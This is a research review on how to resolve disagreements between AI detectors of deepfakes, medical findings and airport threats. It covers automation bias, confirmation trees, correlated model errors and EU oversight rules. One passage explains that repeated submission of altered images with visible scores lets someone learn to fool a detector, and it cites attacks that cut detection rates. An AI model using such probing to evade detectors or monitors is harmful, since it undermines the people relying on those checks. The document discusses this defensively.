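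The 2025 preprint of the paper, also titled *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, reports results for 12 invented cases. Depending on the case, 48% to 95% of the models supported the leading diagnosis. In six cases, the leading diagnosis was not the disease in the case's title. In the case titled "Wilson's disease", for example, 90% of the models favoured post-traumatic stress disorder. If the titles give the correct diagnoses, the leading diagnosis was often wrong, even when support was very high.

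The results also show that such a display would be hard to use. For one kidney disease, the models produced 58 alternative diagnoses, some implausible. A model's origin was also a poor guide. In the test case of familial Mediterranean fever, European models mentioned the disease an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 for American models, so a doctor who trusted the European models more because of the disease's geography would have chosen badly. Abtahi and colleagues describe the system as a demonstration, not a validated clinical tool, and they did not test whether it helps doctors make better decisions.

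### What fact-checkers and clinicians ask for

Many fact-checkers already compare detectors by hand. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. Five of them described cross-checking AI verdicts, for instance by running the same image or video through several tools or looking for a better copy of it. They were especially wary when a tool's confidence didn't match their own sense that something was wrong with the material.

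The fact-checkers' main complaint was that the tools don't explain their results. Four said they didn't understand how the tools calculated their confidence scores or how to read them, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but he would value knowing the reason for the doubt. A Polish fact-checker wanted tools to show the exact frames or part of the audio where they found signs of manipulation, so that she could check them and show them to her readers.

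Fact-checkers also need to show how they reached a verdict. They want readers to be able to repeat each step, and some choose free tools partly for this reason. A reader can upload a video to a public detector and compare the result, but can't repeat a calculation that a newsroom's private software made from several detectors' results.

Showing each detector's result would meet only some of these needs. Five unexplained percentages are no easier to interpret than one, and a second opinion can reassure people too easily. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that he had been about 50% sure an item was AI-generated and that the tool's confidence had increased his own.

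*From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025) reports similar complaints from media organisations in Germany and Ukraine. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found image detectors' results inconclusive because they gave probabilities but no clear signs of manipulation. It judged audio detectors too unreliable for fact-checking. German media also have a legal duty of diligence that requires them to trace and justify their conclusions, and an unexplained score does little to help them do so.

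Deutsche Welle's experience partly supports combining detectors. TrueMedia's pooled results met the broadcaster's standards because they were about equally good on real and fake material, while Hive and tools from Hugging Face did not. Deutsche Welle also wants its journalists to be able to examine material themselves before they consult any AI tool, so that the result doesn't bias them. That precaution would make sense whether a tool shows a combined result or each detector's result separately.

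Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical AI systems that combine several kinds of patient data. Clinicians accepted the systems' findings about images more readily than the overall conclusions, and asked for the evidence from each source so they could apply their own expertise to it. A radiologist, for example, may be better at judging a finding from a scan than one from a blood test.

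These requests show what professionals find missing, but supplying it may not improve their decisions. In the used-car experiment, separate verdicts did little to help participants tell right advice from wrong. However, those participants weren't professionals and had no reason to know when the AI was likely to misread a photograph.

### Which detector fails on which material

Detectors differ so much that it can matter more which one flagged an item than how many did. In September 2025, in *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial image detectors on political images that had circulated on social media, and three detectors on political videos. The material included real items that people had wrongly called fake.

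The image detectors' accuracy ranged from 49% to 94%. Because 86% of the images were fake, a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%, higher than five of the nine tools. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, yet four of the tools scored below 65%.

Two of the tools show how much a detector's errors can depend on the material. Lin and colleagues report each tool's accuracy and the share of fakes it passed as real, and the following counts are calculated from those figures.

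| Tool | Fake images missed | Real images flagged | Fake videos missed | Real videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |

(The paper's text says that Hive tended to flag real videos as fake, but its figures show that Hive's main error was missing fakes.)

On images, an alarm from either tool is strong evidence of a fake. On videos, AI or Not flagged more than half of the real ones, so its alarms are much weaker evidence. Hive rarely flagged a real video but missed two-thirds of the fakes, so the lack of a Hive alarm is only weak evidence that a video is real. If the two tools err independently, the odds of forgery rise by about half when only Hive flags a video and hardly change when only AI or Not does. An analyst who knew these patterns could interpret both disagreements correctly,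 while one who treated the tools as interchangeable would read them the same way. The test included only 32 real videos, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A formula could use these patterns too, if its designers measured each tool's error rates on images and videos separately. A specialist's advantage is knowing details that nobody has measured or entered into the software. For example, the Ukrainian fact-checking group VoxUkraine told Solopova that image tools do much worse on screenshots than on original files. It also found that the tools were usually right when they flagged something as fake, but often missed fakes a person would easily notice. An analyst with that experience would give little weight to a detector's failure to flag a screenshot.

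Some detectors work only on the kind of material they were built for. Incode, a tool mainly for checking people's identities, rejects images in which it can't find a large enough face. Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from a US government research programme, and all three missed more than 80% of the fake images. Their developers had designed them for particular kinds of image generator, so their failure to flag an image from another kind is very weak evidence that the image is real. Averaging their scores with those of the better commercial tools would have lowered the scores of many fakes.

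In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make the case for specialists more directly. They call AI detectors an important tool for forensic experts who know how to question the results and how the detectors can fail. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on media from known generators if nobody has altered the media to fool them. They also cite a study in which fewer than 70% of the alarms from off-the-shelf image detectors were right on difficult tests, and another in which deliberate attacks cut the share of fakes that some detectors caught to below 30%.

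Young and colleagues also point out that better detectors can make the remaining failures more harmful. People trust a detector more as it improves, so they are less likely to question it when it misses a fake. The same would apply to a fused score that was usually right. If one detector caught a fake but the others outweighed it, a per-detector display would at least give the analyst a chance to notice.

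However, showing detailed scores creates a security risk. Someone who can repeatedly submit altered images and see the exact score each time can learn how to fool the detector. Young and colleagues therefore recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting how often they can use the detector, and returning a simple label without a confidence score. Showing every detector's score to an organisation's own analysts is safer than showing it on a public website.

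### Can analysts interpret the conflict?

The case for separate outputs depends on analysts being able to interpret disagreements between detectors. To do that, they need to know how each detector performs on the material they are examining and whether several detectors are likely to make the same mistakes. They also need time to look for other evidence. Without this knowledge and time, they could well do better with a fused score.

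Research on perception gives some reason for optimism. Mishra and colleagues cite studies in which people judged objects by sight and touch, or located things by sight and sound. People gave each sense close to the ideal weight for its reliability. When two senses disagreed strongly, people stopped combining them and treated them as having separate causes, which is roughly what an analyst should do if one detector has failed. People did much better in these studies than in the experiments with gauges and sensor displays.

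The difference may come from experience. People spend their lives learning how far they can trust their eyes and hands, and they usually find out quickly when they are wrong. Analysts get much less practice with detectors. Companies update commercial tools regularly, and new generators change which fakes the tools miss. A newsroom that records each tool's results and compares them with its finished investigations could build up some of this experience. This is harder for most other users because, as Lin and colleagues point out, people who use a detector usually have no reliable way to check its answer.

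## The case for settling conflicts by procedure

A fused score and a per-detector display are both meant to give the analyst better information. Supporters of a fixed procedure doubt that this is enough, because an analyst can follow any kind of output without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An organisation controls some of these conditions, since it can decide in advance who looks at a video, what they see first and what happens when outputs conflict. Each procedure takes time or staff, or leads to missed targets.

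### Judging before seeing any output

The simplest change is to have the analyst examine the video and record a verdict before seeing the detectors' results, as Deutsche Welle wants its journalists to do. No detector can influence the first verdict, and the record shows whether the analyst later changed it. However, the analyst has to examine every video, which is impossible for a team that has 10,000 videos and time for only a few hundred.

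An AI can still influence people's final answers when they judge first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a study in which people assessed pathology images alone and then with an AI's estimate. They moved their second answers towards the AI's estimate, giving it almost as much weight as their own first one. People who were more confident at first moved less. More experienced people also relied less on the AI, which protects them from its errors but may lead them to ignore good advice.

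In other tasks, people tend to keep their first answer whether or not the AI is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten sets of data from earlier experiments. When the AI correctly disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it wrongly disagreed, they adopted its answer 20% of the time. If these are treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, people's d′ for telling good advice from bad was only about 0.4. (In four of the data sets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to estimate how often people switched.)

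### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI assess each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person assesses the case without the AI's help, and that person's answer is final. The procedure never asks people to judge the AI's advice, and at least one person supports every final answer.

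If everyone's errors are independent, and both people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is the chance that a person is right and a is the chance that the AI is right. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 78% of the time, the tree would be right 82% of the time and need a second person in 39% of cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the tree with the same people would be right 87% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

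To test the tree, Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 answers that 1,229 people had given in the earlier experiments. They paired people who had worked without AI, determined what the tree would have decided, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received AI advice.

| Task | AI's accuracy alone | Tree's gain over advised people, in points | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
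| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.65 | 1.49 |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.83 | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 83% | 4.67 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.56 | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 80% | 3.34 | 1.33 |
| False news headlines | 52% | 3.00 | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.23 | 1.20 |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.19 | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.13 | 1.25 |
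| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.27 | 1.30 |

The tree did better on every task, although on four of them the range of uncertainty included no gain. The overall estimated gain was 4.45 points. The rearrest data, which supplied 62% of the cases, probably raised that figure, since the simple average of the ten gains is 3.4.

The tree's gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree. In 1,000 typical cases, the AI would correctly disagree with the person about 210 times. The second person in the tree sides with the AI in 71% of these, compared with 34% for people deciding whether to take its advice, so the tree gets about 78 more right. The AI would wrongly disagree about 130 times. The second person rejects its answer in only 47% of these, compared with 80% for advised people, so the tree gets about 43 more wrong. The tree comes out ahead because the AI is usually right, but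 if a new kind of forgery made the AI wrong more often than right, the tree would do worse than advised people.

The tree was still more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three of those came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so asking a second person was little better than chance.

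The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree uses up to 50% more human work. Berger and colleagues did not test whether an organisation could do better by spending the same money on a second advised person. They also did not run the tree with real staff. The people in their data did not know which cases were in dispute, whereas a real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed on every case. That knowledge might make them more careful or more inclined to raise an alarm.

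A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with a majority vote of three people on six data sets, including deepfake videos, skin cancer images and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was more accurate than the vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. The main reasons to prefer the tree to full automation are therefore accountability and the risk that the AI will fail in unexpected ways.

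An organisation can also adjust the tree's balance between misses and false alarms by moving the AI's alarm threshold. If the AI flags everything, an alarm from either person is enough to flag a case. If it flags nothing, both people must raise an alarm. Thresholds between these extremes give intermediate balances.

The tree settles conflicts between a person and one AI. An organisation with five detectors would need a fused score or some other rule to combine their outputs into a single vote before using the tree.

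### When detectors disagree with each other

Other procedures deal directly with conflicts between detectors. The table shows what four simple rules would do with the 10,000 videos from the earlier example, in which 100 are forged and detectors A and B err independently.

| Rule | Videos people examine | Forgeries passed unexamined | Genuine videos labelled forged unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine if either detector alarms | 2,869 | 3 | 0 |
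| Examine only conflicts and accept agreement | 2,608 | 3 | 198 |
| Examine if A alarms | 1,080 | 10 | 0 |
| Examine if both alarm | 261 | 37 | 0 |

Sending every conflict to a person is a poor use of staff here. In 1,789 of the 2,608 conflicts, only the weaker detector, B, raised an alarm, and just seven of those videos are forged. Accepting the detectors' verdict whenever they agree also does harm, because three-quarters of the videos that both flag are genuine. Having people examine those videos too would add only 10% to the work.

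With more detectors, software can refer cases with close votes to a person. Suppose five detectors each catch 80% of forgeries and wrongly flag 20% of genuine videos, again with independent errors. A majority vote would get 5.8% of videos wrong. If the software decided only the cases with votes of 5–0 or 4–1, it would get 0.7% of all videos wrong, but people would have to examine 26% of them. The benefit shrinks if the detectors share errors, because a shared mistake produces a lopsided vote, and the software then decides the case instead of referring it.

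Another proposal is to show a fused score by default and reveal the separate outputs only when they conflict. Analysts would have less to read, and they would know to look more closely when the extra panel appeared. With detectors A and B, however, the panel would appear for 26% of videos, and only 1.3% of those would be forged, barely more than the 1% base rate. Analysts might soon learn to ignore it, as they do with alarms that are usually false. Designers could reserve the panel for large conflicts between good detectors, but they would need experiments to find out whether this improved analysts' decisions.

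### Automatic rules at the airport

Airports handle alarms from explosives detectors either by human judgement or by an automatic rule. The detectors draw a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain a bomb. In some countries, the screener inspects the framed area and can clear the bag if the alarm looks false. In others, every bag with an alarm goes to a second checkpoint, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives.

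Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied a danger of letting screeners clear alarms. They tested professional screeners at an international airport and analysed data from 99 of them. (The paper gives the number tested as 115 in its highlights and 112 elsewhere.) Each screener judged 534 images, with 15 seconds for each. Bombs appeared in 12% of the images, and guns and knives in 6% each.

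The detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, meaning that the detector marked something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. A third group saw an equal mix of the two.

Screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives, by roughly eight percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent. Screeners recognised most of the miscues as wrong alarms, so they were not simply trusting the detector. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. The size of the effect is uncertain because the mixed group saw half as many miscues as the miscue group but did no better on knives.

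Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to the second checkpoint, either automatically or by clearly instructing screeners to send it. Staff there could find a knife even if the detector had marked the wrong object. The experiment didn't test this procedure, but the procedure would remove the decision that seems to have distracted the screeners.

Sending every flagged bag to the second checkpoint would mean more searches of harmless bags, because current detectors of this kind wrongly flag 6% to 20% of bags. Huegli and colleagues think airports could manage without extra staff if newer scanners keep that rate at 5% or lower. They also want screeners to keep inspecting every image. Screeners in all three groups found at least 90% of the bombs, although the detector marked only 75%, so a rule that cleared every unflagged bag would let through bombs that screeners would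 have found.

This experiment used a single detector, but the same problem could arise with several. An analyst busy working out why two tools disagree about a face may miss an altered background.

### AI agents as arbiters

Some developers now use another AI to resolve conflicts between detectors. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs seven forensic detectors on an image, each specialising in one or more kinds of manipulation, such as fully generated pictures, altered faces or objects pasted in from another photograph. For each detector, an AI agent examines the image, the score and a short description of what the detector can do. It discards the result if, for example, a face detector was run on a picture with no face, or the score is too close to the threshold to mean much. A final agent weighs the remaining results against the image,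 gives a verdict and names the detector that decided it.

The researchers compared versions of this system with simple fusion on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from sources that were not in the detectors' training data.

| Method | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Manipulated images credited to a suitable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fusion | 100 | 93 | 61 |
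| Agents using Gemma 4 | 95 | 53 | 74 |
| The same, with GPT-5 as judge | 86 | 18 | 72 |

The agents greatly reduced false alarms but in doing so missed up to 14 manipulated images. Replacing Gemma 4 with GPT-5 as the judge raised the system's d′ from about 1.6 to 2.0, so the stronger judge improved discrimination as well as raising the threshold. But simple fusion was a weak baseline, because it flagged an image whenever any detector's score passed 0.5. Under that rule, seven independent detectors with false-alarm rates of only 10% would flag 52% of authentic images. A formula that used each detector's measured error rates might have done much better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

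The judge's verdict gives the analyst a new single output. Unlike a fused score, it comes with a reason, but the reason can be wrong even when the verdict is right. With GPT-5 as judge, the system caught 86 manipulated images, but for 14 of them it credited a detector that wasn't designed for the manipulation in the image. An analyst who followed up that detector's evidence would be looking for the wrong kind of manipulation.

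Li and colleagues didn't test human analysts, so their results can't show whether people check such verdicts or accept them. An organisation could reduce the risk by using the agent as the machine vote in a confirmation tree, so the first person judges the image before seeing the agent's verdict.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which mention automation bias by name. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

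Awareness may help only partly, since warning the students in Skitka's experiment did not reduce omissions. The duty is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

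The two-person rule guards against false matches but not missed ones, because nobody reviews a face that the system failed to match. It can also lead people to reject true matches. If each person independently confirmed 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, both would confirm 4% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. This calculation assumes independent judgments, so the word "separately" matters. Two people who both start from the system's proposed match may make the same mistake, and adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

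These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

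### When the outputs agree and are wrong

A procedure that starts only when detectors disagree does nothing when they all make the same mistake. The confirmation tree has a similar weakness. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, partly because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. A fixed procedure may make such errors harder to notice, because staff can reasonably feel that they have done what the organisation asked.

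Defenders can reply that the other two approaches have the same problem. If detectors A and B both miss a forgery, a fused score will show a 0.04% chance of forgery and a per-detector display will show two reassuring results. An analyst who judges first at least has a chance to object before seeing either output.

Organisations can also check some of the cases on which the detectors agree, but random checks reveal little when forgeries are rare. In the running example, 7,131 videos go unflagged by both detectors, and three of them are forged. A random sample of 500 unflagged videos would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the three.

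Planting known forgeries among the videos would be more informative. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Together with covert tests, these images raise the share of bags that seem to contain a forbidden item to about 2% to 4%. A newsroom or platform could learn which planted forgeries get past all its detectors and its analysts. The test would cover only known methods of forgery, so the organisation would have to add examples whenever a new generator appeared.

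## Whether disagreement between detectors signals an error

The three views differ partly over how strongly disagreement between detectors suggests an error. Disagreement may mean that a detector has made a mistake, or only that imperfect detectors are bound to disagree. Which is more likely depends on why the detectors disagree and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Why detectors disagree

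Aviation engineers faced this problem in the 1990s, when new cockpit warning systems began to overlap with older ones. *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes how the ground proximity warning system and a newer, enhanced version run side by side to warn pilots about terrain. Engineers designed the enhanced system to warn earlier. Pilots learn this in training, so they expect it to sound alone at times. When it does, it usually means the older system will also warn them if they do nothing.

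Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, attribute conflicts between alerting systems to sensor error and differences in the systems' logic. Their model treats a situation as a point in a space whose axes are the quantities the systems measure. Each system warns when the point is in a particular region of that space. If the point is in only one system's region, the two systems will conflict even if both work perfectly.

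Two detectors can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose one system warns when an aircraft is less than 30 seconds from hitting terrain, and another warns when terrain is less than 2 kilometres away. If the aircraft approaches at 100 metres per second, the time-based system warns at 3 kilometres and the distance-based system warns ten seconds later. At 50 metres per second, the distance-based system warns first, at 2 kilometres, and the time-based system follows at 1.5 kilometres.

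Sensor error can make a system warn when it should stay silent, or stay silent when it should warn. In Kuchar's example, a faulty terrain database delays the enhanced system, so the older one warns first. A pilot who expects the enhanced system to warn first may then distrust a correct warning. Song's *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* extends the model to compare how much each cause contributes to disagreement and to find the conflicts that can lead to disaster.

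Image detectors also differ in what they look for. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran five detection methods on 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 200 genuine photographs. One method, SynthID, checks only for a hidden watermark. It found none in the 145 AI images posted before 25 April 2026, probably because OpenAI had not yet started adding it. The lack of a SynthID alarm on those images is not evidence that they are genuine.

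Another of the five, a model from a project called Community Forensics, had a threshold that was set too high. In a larger test, it flagged only 150 of 2,000 AI images and one of 2,000 photographs, although its scores did separate the two groups at a much lower threshold. A flag from this model was therefore strong evidence that an image was AI-generated, but the lack of a flag, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, was almost no evidence that it was a photograph.

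A detector may also appear to disagree because it has stopped working. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Fusion Under Component Failure* on faults in a system they built from three image detectors that produce five scores. At first, a detector that couldn't open a file returned a score of 0, which the system treated as "certainly real". On some Apple computers, a software fault wiped out three of the five scores without warning, and the same document received a 100% chance of being AI-generated on one run and 2% on another. Those three scores came from versions of a single detector, so they failed together.

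### How often good detectors split

Even detectors with the same logic and no faults will often disagree. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, says that if detectors err independently and each is right more often than not, the accuracy of their majority approaches 100% as their number grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that disagreement also becomes more common. They define a split as at least two votes on each side, since a lone dissenting vote could be one detector's slip. For K independent detectors, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p:

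chance of a split = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one detector is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. The table shows the formula's results for panels of five and fifteen detectors.

| Accuracy of each detector | Five: majority right | Five: split | Fifteen: majority right | Fifteen: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
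| 60% | 68% | 58% | 79% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% | 44% | 95% | 96% |
| 80% | 94% | 26% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 90% | 99% | 8% | 99.997% | 45% |

Detectors can disagree often even when the majority is almost always right. If 20 detectors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two detectors are wrong in about 61% of cases.

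In this model, when each detector is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel splits more often than its majority is right. This first happens with six detectors at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. It never happens at 80% or above. The threshold comes from two probabilities that shrink as the number of detectors, K, grows. With accuracy p and error rate q = 1 − p, the chance that all the detectors agree shrinks roughly in proportion to p^K, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly in proportion to (2√(pq))^K. These rates are equal when p = 0.8.

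When detectors disagree, the majority is still usually right, so a split alone is not a reliable sign of an error. With 14 detectors that are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. If an analyst learns only that the panel has split, the probability that the majority is right falls to about 93.5%.

The size of the majority matters much more. If the majority leads by d votes, the chance that it is right is:

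1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

In an 8–6 split among detectors that are each 70% accurate, the majority leads by two votes (d = 2) and has an 84.5% chance of being right. Opposing votes cancel out, so this is the same chance as when two detectors agree and there are no others. With five such detectors, the majority is right 98.6% of the time in a 5–0 vote, 92.7% in a 4–1 vote and 70% in a 3–2 vote, which is no better than one detector alone.

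These percentages are averages over alarms and all-clears, so the base rate still matters. If 1% of videos are forged, and each of the five detectors has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a video that all five flag has a 41% chance of being forged. If only three flag it, the chance is 2.3%.

Splits between detectors are more informative when some cases are harder than others. Sasahara and colleagues describe 14 detectors that are right 89% of the time on half the cases and 51% on the rest, an average of 70%. They split on nearly all the hard cases and on 47% of the easy ones, so a near-unanimous vote almost guarantees that the case is easy. But the majority is right only 76% of the time overall, compared with 94% if the detectors were 70% accurate on every case.

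Counting disagreements between detectors can't show that a new generator has begun to fool most of the panel, because detectors that are wrong 70% of the time disagree exactly as often as detectors that are right 70% of the time.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

When three independent detectors that are each 70% accurate agree, they are right 92.7% of the time. Three copies of one such detector always agree but are right only 70% of the time, even though the analyst sees the same unanimous verdict.

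Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels between these extremes, using 14 detectors with 70% accuracy. Independent detectors would all be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying variables that determined whether each detector was right, this happened about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Splits fell from 95% of cases to 82.5% and 63%. Shared errors therefore made unanimous verdicts more common but less reliable.

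For two detectors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates chance overlap from shared error. Applied to missed forgeries, it reads:

chance that both miss = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the detectors' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. In the running example, detector A misses 10 of every 100 forgeries and detector B misses 30. If their misses are independent, B catches 7 of the 10 that A misses, and both miss the other 3. If the correlation is 0.28, B catches only about 3 of A's 10, and both miss about 7.

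### How often AI systems err together

Gorbett and colleagues took the figure of 0.28 from their own measurements of language models, not forgery detectors. They tested how well 15 models could judge whether statements were true, using both the models' answers and classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With the classifiers, pairs of models disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. When two models both answered that a statement was true, it was false between 8% and 37% of the time on three of the datasets, but less than 3% of the time on a fourth, which consisted of simple factual claims.

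Choosing models from different developers helped little, and the accuracy of the individual models mattered more. With one type of classifier, using different developers cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

A larger panel gave similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

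effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure past about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. But Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable.

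Multiple-choice questions have several wrong answers, but models often choose the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small exploratory test that models from different companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. Detectors that can only report "forged" or "genuine" have just one possible wrong answer for each video, so any two that are wrong about the same video agree.

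An analyst can't use brand names to judge whether detectors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated a link between the two. It also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so detectors may still share mistakes as they improve.

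The most direct evidence on image detectors comes from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims about events. For 37% of the images, at least three-quarters of the detectors wrongly classified them as real. With independent detectors that had the same hit rates, this would have happened for roughly 12%. The ten conventional visual detectors in the test all missed the same 94 images, about four times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

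Detectors that worked in different ways shared fewer misses. Google's general-purpose model Gemini caught 45 of the 94 images that every visual detector had missed, perhaps because such models can also use knowledge of events. The visual detector B-Free caught 33% of the images that Gemini missed, close to its 36% hit rate on all the AI images, so its misses were nearly independent of Gemini's. But Yu and colleagues chose these cases as examples, and combining detectors helped less consistently overall. When they paired detectors from different groups and flagged an image if either detector did, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra catches in almost half of the pairs.

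Ali found less overlap. The highest correlation between the AI images caught by any two of the five methods was 0.35. In the larger test of three detectors on 4,000 images, all three missed 86 of the 2,000 AI images, compared with an expected 58 if their misses had been independent. At least two detectors wrongly flagged each of 33 photographs, compared with an expected 19. This test was probably easier, since every AI image came from one generator and every photograph was at least 12 years old.

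Training data can also make detectors differ in useful ways. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) combined two face-forgery detectors that had learned from different data and relied on different cues. One scored a random fake above a random genuine item 91.3% of the time, and the other 90% of the time. Averaging their scores raised this to 94%.

### Disagreement as a predictor of error

Disagreement predicts error in at least one medical system. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial system that checks brain scans for bleeding and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They trained five other models for the same task and compared the models' results with the system's on 2,919 scans.

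| | System right | System wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the system | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The system was about four times as likely to be wrong when a model disagreed with it. A hospital that rechecked every disagreement would review 45% of the scans and find 77% of the system's errors. Even so, the system was right in almost two-thirds of the disagreements, and the rechecks would miss 138 errors. Most of those involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it, which are probably hard for radiologists too.

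The value of a warning also depended on how common bleeding was and whether the system reported it. Fang and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists reviewed only the cases with the strongest disagreement. When the system reported bleeding, the gain in accuracy outweighed the burden of false warnings whether 5%, 15% or 30% of patients had a bleed. When it reported no bleeding, this was true only at 30%, because at the lower rates its negative results were already nearly always right. The study used past scans and assumed that radiologists would correct the errors they were warned about.

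### What an analyst needs to know

Counting votes can mislead an analyst who doesn't know the detectors. Ali reports how many images were flagged by at least one of the five methods, by at least two, and so on. The counts below come from those figures.

| Methods that raised an alarm | AI images | Genuine photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 144 |
| One | 13 | 52 |
| Two | 45 | 4 |
| Three or four | 138 | 0 |

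When two of the five methods raised an alarm, the majority verdict was "genuine", and it was wrong for 45 of 49 images. SynthID and the Community Forensics model rarely raised an alarm, so they were usually in the majority, and their "genuine" votes were weak evidence. When only one method raised an alarm, that alarm was wrong four times in five, even though half of the images were AI-generated.

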